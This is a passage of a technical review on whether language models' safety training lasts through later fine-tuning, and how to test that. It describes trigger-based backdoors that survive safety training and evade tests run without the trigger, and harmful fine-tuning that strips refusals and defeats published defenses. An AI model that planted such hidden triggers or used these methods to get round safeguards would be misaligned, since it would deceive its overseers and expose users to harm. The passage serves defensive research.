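| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Alignment questions | 0.46 | 0.07 |
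| Following OpenAI's behavior rules | 0.27 | 0.16 |

Both models became worse at giving medical advice, but the harmful behavior spread much less to other subjects in the trait-trained model. This is evidence about generalization, which most studies of refusal don't provide. The comparison is not a matched fork, because only one model had been through an RL stage. Jagadeesh and colleagues point out that large amounts of ordinary RL might have given the same protection. Testing this would require applying the same medical fine-tuning to the ordinary-RL model they used for comparison in the prompt test.

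### When unwanted behavior persists

Later training can also fail to remove behavior that developers don't want. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to show unwanted behavior only when the prompt contained a trigger, and found that this behavior could survive later safety training.

The trigger may explain much of this. If it never appears in the safety data and the model already refuses the requests in that data, training has almost nothing to correct. The planted behavior can then persist, much as Lubana and colleagues' networks could keep relying on the box after training on clean images.

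A language model can learn to refuse a request but comply when the same request contains a trigger. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 harmful examples that contained three trigger words and 100 refusals that did not. The resulting model gave harmful answers to 4.2% of harmful requests without the trigger words and 63.3% of those with them. A safety test without the trigger can therefore miss the behavior. Because both kinds of examples were in the same stage, the experiment doesn't test whether what a model learns in one stage survives a later one.

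Wanted and unwanted traits may therefore both persist because later training does little to change them. Planted behavior with a hidden trigger doesn't appear when the trigger is absent, so safety data without the trigger doesn't train it away. In Plaut's experiment, the helpfulness data rarely discouraged asking questions first. Ordinary refusal is less protected, because almost any instruction dataset trains the opening words of a reply, usually toward compliance.

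Harmful compliance is also easy to remove when it isn't tied to a trigger, as the recovery with ten safety examples shows, so bad behavior is unlikely to be inherently more durable than good behavior. A planted behavior can survive even though it comes from far less data than pretraining does. This counts against elasticity as a general explanation, because the amount of data alone evidently doesn't determine which behavior lasts.

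Persistence could still have other causes. Jagadeesh and colleagues' fine-tuning data directly opposed good medical advice, and most of the protection was on subjects other than medicine. They suggest that RL may strengthen a general beneficial character in the model. If so, RL might also entrench an unwanted character, but their experiment did not test that.

### Why the studies disagree

The studies differ in several ways at once. The table lists some of the main results, with learning rates in brackets where they help the comparison.

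| Study | Model | Later training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues, 2023 | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Alpaca, all weights (0.00002) | Harmful answers: 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Qi and colleagues, 2024 | Gemma-1.1-7B-IT | Conversation summaries | Harmful answers: 1.8% → 2.0% |
| *When Safety Routing Breaks* | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 100 Alpaca examples, all weights (0.00005) | Harmful answers: 6.2% → 75.4% |
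| *When Safety Routing Breaks* | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 100 Alpaca examples, LoRA (0.0002) | Harmful answers: 6.2% → 2.4% |
| Plaut | Four models, 7 to 14 billion weights | DPO for helpfulness, LoRA | 84% of safety gain remained |
| Jagadeesh and colleagues | OpenAI model after trait RL | Bad medical advice | Three broader alignment scores fell by 0.10 on average, against 0.36 before RL |

How much safety training survives further fine-tuning probably depends most on whether the later data oppose the behavior it taught. Harmful examples broke refusal in every model Qi and colleagues tested, while the effects of harmless data ranged from almost none to severe.

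Training settings also matter. The Llama-2 run on Alpaca took roughly 400 updates, while the Llama-3.1 run took 25 but did far more damage. The shorter run had a learning rate 2.5 times as high, smaller batches and repeated examples. Qi and colleagues' tests with other settings also suggest that such differences can increase the damage, but the two runs used different models and judges, so we can't tell how much the settings contributed.

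Fine-tuning with LoRA on 100 examples may have done little harm partly because the adapter had learned little in about 20 updates, since the damage appeared after 5,000 examples. Plaut's use of LoRA and DPO might also have limited the loss of safety, but DPO sharply reduced refusal in Lu and colleagues' experiment.

The effect of model size is harder to assess. Ji and colleagues found that larger models from one family initially lost their trained behavior faster, but Llama-2 and Gemma, which are about the same size, responded very differently to the same summaries. Plaut's four models come from different families, so their results can't isolate the effect of size either.

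Some of the disagreement comes from how the studies report their results. We can put Qi and colleagues' Alpaca result on a scale similar to Plaut's by using the Llama-2 base model, which gave 68.6% harmful answers, as the zero point. Safety training lowered that rate to 0.3%, and fine-tuning on Alpaca raised it to 16.1%, so about 77% of the improvement remained. The comparison is rough because Plaut's zero point is a model that also had the later training. Still, 77% is fairly close to the 84% that Plaut describes as persistence, even though a model that gives seriously harmful answers to one in six harmful requests is clearly unsafe.

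## Methods for making safety training last, and how to test them

A developer can try to protect safety training before further fine-tuning begins, while it runs, or after it ends. A developer who releases a model's weights can rely only on the first option, because whoever downloads the weights controls any further fine-tuning and what happens after it. Two methods discussed earlier, putting safety text last in pretraining and training with noise, are applied before further fine-tuning begins.

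### Refusals in natural wording

Many chat models refuse in nearly the same words each time. Half of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's replies to harmful requests began "I cannot provide information", while the most common opening for harmless requests began only about 1% of replies. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* that such stock refusals are easy to learn and equally easy to overwrite. In their tests, a model learned a fixed refusal about as fast as an arbitrary fixed sentence, within roughly 100 updates.

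Their method trains a model on reasoned refusals instead. They generate these by weakening a chat model's habit of giving stock refusals, then asking it to analyze why each request is harmful and respond accordingly. They then train a base model on 1,000 harmful requests with these answers, mixed with 9,000 ordinary instructions. The later stage trains the model on 10,000 harmless instructions from Alpaca. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that received a harmful answer before and after that stage.

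| Base model | Fixed refusals | Chat model's usual answers | Reasoned refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.3 → 74.8 | 46.5 → 63.8 | 28.8 → 58.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 23.9 → 86.5 | 18.3 → 73.2 | 10.5 → 70.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 41.9 → 79.8 | 37.7 → 68.7 | 35.1 → 60.6 |

Reasoned refusals produced the safest models at both points, but even these models ended up answering most harmful requests harmfully. They also did not always retain more of their initial safety. In Qwen, the harmful rate rose by 30 points with reasoned refusals and 26 with fixed ones, so the better final score came entirely from a better start. Only Llama clearly lost less safety with reasoned refusals, with its harmful rate rising by 26 points rather than 38. Llama also retained more with reasoned refusals when the later stage was grade-school mathematics. Its refusal rate fell from 67.7% to 34.2% with reasoned refusals,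 and from 60.6% to 16.2% with fixed ones.

A second experiment gives better evidence about whether safety training lasts. Zhang and colleagues sampled 50 answers to each prompt from one model, then used DPO to train four versions that differed only in the rule for choosing the preferred answer. After DPO, all four had harmful rates between 12% and 15%. After the same harmless fine-tuning, the rate was 58.6% for the version trained on the safe answers that were most probable under the original model, and 65.8% for the one trained on the least probable. The first version had been slightly more harmful before this fine-tuning, so a developer choosing between these two by their scores at that point would have picked the one that became more harmful afterward.

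Llama refused harmless requests that merely look dangerous about as often after training on reasoned refusals (9.6%) as after training on fixed refusals (9.2%). But by a strict count, slightly fewer of its answers contained specific, usable harmful detail after training on fixed refusals (4.0%) than after training on reasoned ones (5.2%).

### Safety judgments in the pretraining text

Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, start much earlier, in pretraining. They split each document into pieces of about 100 words, use a small classifier to label each piece "safe" or "unsafe", and insert the label after the piece. An "unsafe" label is followed by an end-of-document marker, so the model learns to stop there. They add the same kind of labels to the SFT answers. The trained model then labels its own output as it writes.

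They pretrained a model with 1.7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens this way. It complied with none of the harmful test requests after further fine-tuning on mathematics, and with 7% after fine-tuning on harmful examples. Two comparison models complied with more than 75% after the harmful examples. These results depend on the original developer still controlling the fine-tuning and the prompts, because the researchers mixed about 30 of each model's earlier SFT examples into the new data and made their own model start every reply with a verdict. Without both measures, their model complied with 20.8% of the requests after mathematics and 79.5% after harmful examples.

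They also trained a version that saw verdicts only during SFT. Both versions withstood the mathematics stage, but as harmful fine-tuning went on, the SFT-only version soon stopped judging its output, while the pretrained version mostly continued. This resembles the benefit of early exposure that Feng and colleagues found, but it doesn't show that timing was the cause, because the pretrained version had also seen far more verdicts and was better at recognizing unsafe text.

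Removing harmful text may not be enough. In an artificial world of drugs and their effects, Li and colleagues removed every statement that answered questions about which drug causes a given harm, but kept statements about each drug's side effects. After harmless fine-tuning, the model still answered 43% of such questions, probably by reversing what it knew about side effects. Adding verdicts cut this to 2%. Also removing the statements about side effects worked, but it lowered accuracy on safe questions from 73% to 54%.

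### Training against simulated updates

Ordinary safety training minimizes the safety loss at the current weights. A developer can instead minimize the loss that would remain after someone fine-tunes the model further:

minimize over θ: L_safe(θ′) + λ · L_keep(θ), where θ′ = θ − η∇L_B(θ)

The inner step simulates one update of a later stage B and produces the weights θ′. The outer objective uses L_safe to score θ′ on safety and L_keep to score the original weights on general ability. The parameter λ sets the balance between the two terms.

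Simulating a later stage during safety training can protect a model against that stage but make it more vulnerable to a different one. The tiny network from earlier, which computes u₁v₁x₁ + u₂v₂x₂, shows both effects. Suppose the safety example has the input (1,1) and target 2. A model with u₁v₁ = 2 and u₂v₂ = 0 fits it perfectly, and so does one where both products are 1, so the ordinary training loss is the same for both. If stage B then trains on the input (1,0) with target 1, the first model's output on the safety example falls to 1, while the second model's stays at 2. An objective that simulates B therefore favors the second model. But if the real later stage has the input (0,1) with target 0, the second model's output on the safety example falls to 1 and the first model's doesn't change.

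Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, simulate 64 updates instead of one, drawing on several kinds of fine-tuning. Differentiating through that many updates may not be feasible, so they compute the safety gradient at θ′ and apply it directly to θ. The choice of safety loss matters a great deal. When they tried to keep the attacker's loss high, training made that loss very high for the first few simulated updates, but it soon fell again. For hazardous knowledge, training the attacked model to spread its probability widely over possible tokens gave protection throughout the simulated run.

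On multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, Tamirisa and colleagues' protected model scored an average of 35.2% after 26 fine-tuning attacks, compared with 70.5% for the undefended model and 25% for guessing. Its general-knowledge score fell from 67.3% to 54.7%. The method was less effective at protecting refusal. Attempts to get harmful answers succeeded about 64% of the time after fine-tuning, compared with 73% for an ordinary refusal-trained model, and a rating of conversational ability fell from 8.1 to 6.3. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that protection varied when the attacker trained an adapter or used some learning rates outside the simulated range.

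*Vaccine* (Huang, Hu and Liu, 2024) simulates how harmful fine-tuning changes the model's hidden states, rather than simulating the fine-tuning updates themselves. Each training step makes two passes through the model. The first finds the small shift in hidden states that would raise the safety loss most, and the second updates the weights to keep the loss low despite that shift. This prepares the model for a worst case instead of the random changes used in training with Gaussian noise. Storing the shifts and gradients for every layer takes a lot of memory, so *Targeted Vaccine* (2024) explores shifting only selected layers.

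### Re-evaluations of these defenses

Independent tests have been much less encouraging. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) applied six defenses, including Vaccine, to four chat models and then fine-tuned them on harmful examples for longer than many defenses are designed for. All 72 runs made the model more harmful. In the most severe setting, the defended Llama-3.1 models ended between 0.515 and 0.527 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, and the undefended model ended at 0.528.

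One defense did keep harmfulness below 0.07 on one model throughout. But that model began with a capability score of 0.425, compared with 0.664 without the defense, so the defense may have substantially reduced its capability. Each run used a single random seed, so small differences between defenses are unreliable, but this matters little for a result that went the same way 72 times. Zloczower and colleagues also describe earlier tests by Qi, Wei and others, in which changes to the random seed, training software, learning-rate schedule or data overturned claims about two defenses, including Tamirisa and colleagues' method.

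In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) searched over training settings because a defense that works at one learning rate might fail at another. For each combination of model and attack, they tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's general-knowledge score by no more than a tenth. The attacks included both full fine-tuning and adapters. All 21 models, including five with published defenses, reached a harmfulness of at least 0.74 out of 1. Tamirisa and colleagues' released model was somewhat less harmful in the worst case than the undefended model, but it scored about 18% on general knowledge before any attack, compared with 45% for the undefended model.

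A defense that fails these tests against determined attackers could still prevent accidental damage. Hossain and colleagues also tried a weaker attack, with at most 64 updates and 2% harmful data. Booster, a defense that simulates one harmful update, reduced harmfulness after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07 in Qwen3-8B once they had tuned its settings. In Llama-3-8B, it reduced harmfulness only from 0.56 to 0.41. They tuned the settings against this same attack, so the Qwen result may not carry over to other mild fine-tuning.

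### Protection during later fine-tuning

A developer who controls the later stage can replay some of the safety data during it. This adds little training, and it preserved most of the reasoning in Sheikh's experiment. Li and colleagues' result suggests that replaying about 30 examples can help, but they removed replay and the forced opening verdict together, so we can't tell how much replay contributed by itself.

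*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* needs no safety data. For each batch, the method does the following:

1. Compute the loss on every example and drop those with unusually high or low losses.
2. Compute the size of the gradient for each remaining example.
3. Train only on the examples closest to the median gradient size, a fifth as many as were in the batch.

The researchers fine-tuned three chat models on four tasks in sequence: general instructions, mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension. Averaged over the four checkpoints, Qwen2.5-7B gave harmful answers 36.7% of the time with ordinary fine-tuning, 31.1% with a random selection of examples, and 10.2% with this method. For Llama-3.1-8B, the rates were 44.2%, 31.9% and 18.3%. Average task scores were about as good as with ordinary fine-tuning, so the models had not simply learned less.

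Examples with large gradients tended to have short answers, averaging 11.5 tokens, compared with 54.6 for those near the median. Chat models usually answer at length, so a one-word target requires a large change at the start of the reply. Refusal also seems most fragile there, which could explain why leaving these examples out protects it. If so, rewriting short answers in the model's usual style might work as well as discarding them.

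Limiting the size of each batch's gradient barely helped, and Qwen's harmful rate was still 31.2%. The researchers take this as evidence that the choice of examples matters more than the size of the updates, but the evidence is weak because their optimizer, a version of Adam, rescales gradients and so cancels much of the limit's effect.

Selecting examples adds 51% to the computation. Choosing the examples with the smallest gradients instead made the models even safer but lowered task scores by 0.8 to 1.9 points. The four-task runs used LoRA adapters. Full fine-tuning would be a harder test, because updating all the weights did far more damage in the 100-example Alpaca comparison described earlier.

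### Repairs after fine-tuning

If fine-tuning has already damaged safety, a developer can try to repair the weights directly. One way is to add back a safety task vector, the difference between an aligned model and its unaligned version:

θ_repaired = θ_fine-tuned + λ(θ_aligned − θ_unaligned)

Another method is to move the fine-tuned weights partway back toward the checkpoint where fine-tuning started. This shrinks the whole fine-tuning update, including the useful part.

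Suppose a linear model's tendency to refuse equals its first weight, and safety training raised the weights from (0,0) to (2,0). A new task has the input (−1,1) and target 0. The model outputs −2 on it, so fine-tuning moves the weights to (1,1), which solves the task but halves the refusal score. Adding back half the safety vector, which is the change made by safety training, gives (2,1). This fully restores refusal but loses half the progress on the task. Moving the weights halfway back to (2,0) instead gives (1.5,0.5), which loses the same amount of task progress but restores only half of the lost refusal. The safety vector works better here because it points only along the direction that refusal uses. In real models that direction may also carry useful changes, as Ponkshe and colleagues found when removing part of an update reduced both harmful behavior and math performance.

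A safety vector may also transfer badly if fine-tuning has changed the model a lot, as some of Lin and colleagues' mathematics updates did. Adding too much of the vector could cause unnecessary refusals, so a developer has to choose λ by testing the model on both harmful and harmless requests.

*Panacea* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) also uses repair. It reports that models trained with "vaccination" defenses still learned harmful behavior within a few updates. Adding random noise to the fine-tuned weights made the models less harmful but worse at the new task, so the method optimizes the change to the weights instead. The random-noise result matters for testing repairs because a damaged model may score as less harmful simply by giving worse answers to everything.

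Any repair should also beat a brief round of safety training, which was enough to restore refusals in *When Safety Routing Breaks*.

### What a sound test needs

The basic test starts with two copies of the same model, giving one the protective method and the other ordinary safety training. Both need to be tested before and after the same later training. When Zhang and colleagues trained Mistral with DPO, both versions initially gave harmful answers to fewer than 0.2% of requests, but after training on 10,000 harmless instructions, both gave them to more than 70%.

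The copies should also start at similar levels of safety, which most of these studies did not ensure. Otherwise, a small loss of safety can be misleading. The harmful rate of one of Zhang and colleagues' Llama models rose only from 77% to 82%, because the model had little safety left to lose. Researchers could save several checkpoints during safety training and compare those with matching scores. They should match the probability of refusing as well as the refusal rate, because models with refusal rates near 100% can still differ in that probability. Li and colleagues' three main models all had rates near 100% before further fine-tuning.

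Tests should vary the share of later training examples that oppose the safety training, using levels such as 0%, 2%, 10% and 100%. Intermediate levels matter because the dispatch experiment showed that a few conflicting examples can be enough to counteract the earlier training. Most tests of these methods use only 0% or 100%. Zhang and colleagues and the gradient-selection study used harmless data, while Zloczower and colleagues used only harmful examples. Hossain and colleagues' weak attack is an exception, with 2% harmful examples.

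Running several later stages in a row would show whether damage accumulates. The gradient-selection study ran four, but its main safety figures are averages over all of them, so they don't show whether the protection lasted to the end. It would help to report each stage separately and vary the order. Tests should also cover full fine-tuning and adapters, a range of learning rates, and longer runs. The protected and unprotected copies should get the same search over settings, because picking the worst of 40 noisy results exaggerates the harm somewhat.

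Tests also need more random seeds. If results vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 4 points, then with three seeds per method, two methods have to differ by about 9 points to pass the usual 5% significance test. Many of the differences between methods are smaller than that. The seeds should vary for the safety training as well as the later stage, because two runs of the same safety method could produce checkpoints that differ in durability.

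Every comparison should measure capability, unnecessary refusals, and how well each copy learned the new task. The harmful requests should include kinds that neither stage covered, and situations other than chat, such as agent tasks. Zhang and colleagues checked for unnecessary refusals right after safety training but not after the later stage, though a developer would need to know about them then too.

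Even a thorough test of refusals would mainly measure whether the model retains its safety training. Testing how that training shapes later generalization requires a later stage that teaches something new, as Jagadeesh and colleagues' medical fine-tuning did. The main experiments on the methods in this section test only whether the model still refuses, or still lacks hazardous knowledge.
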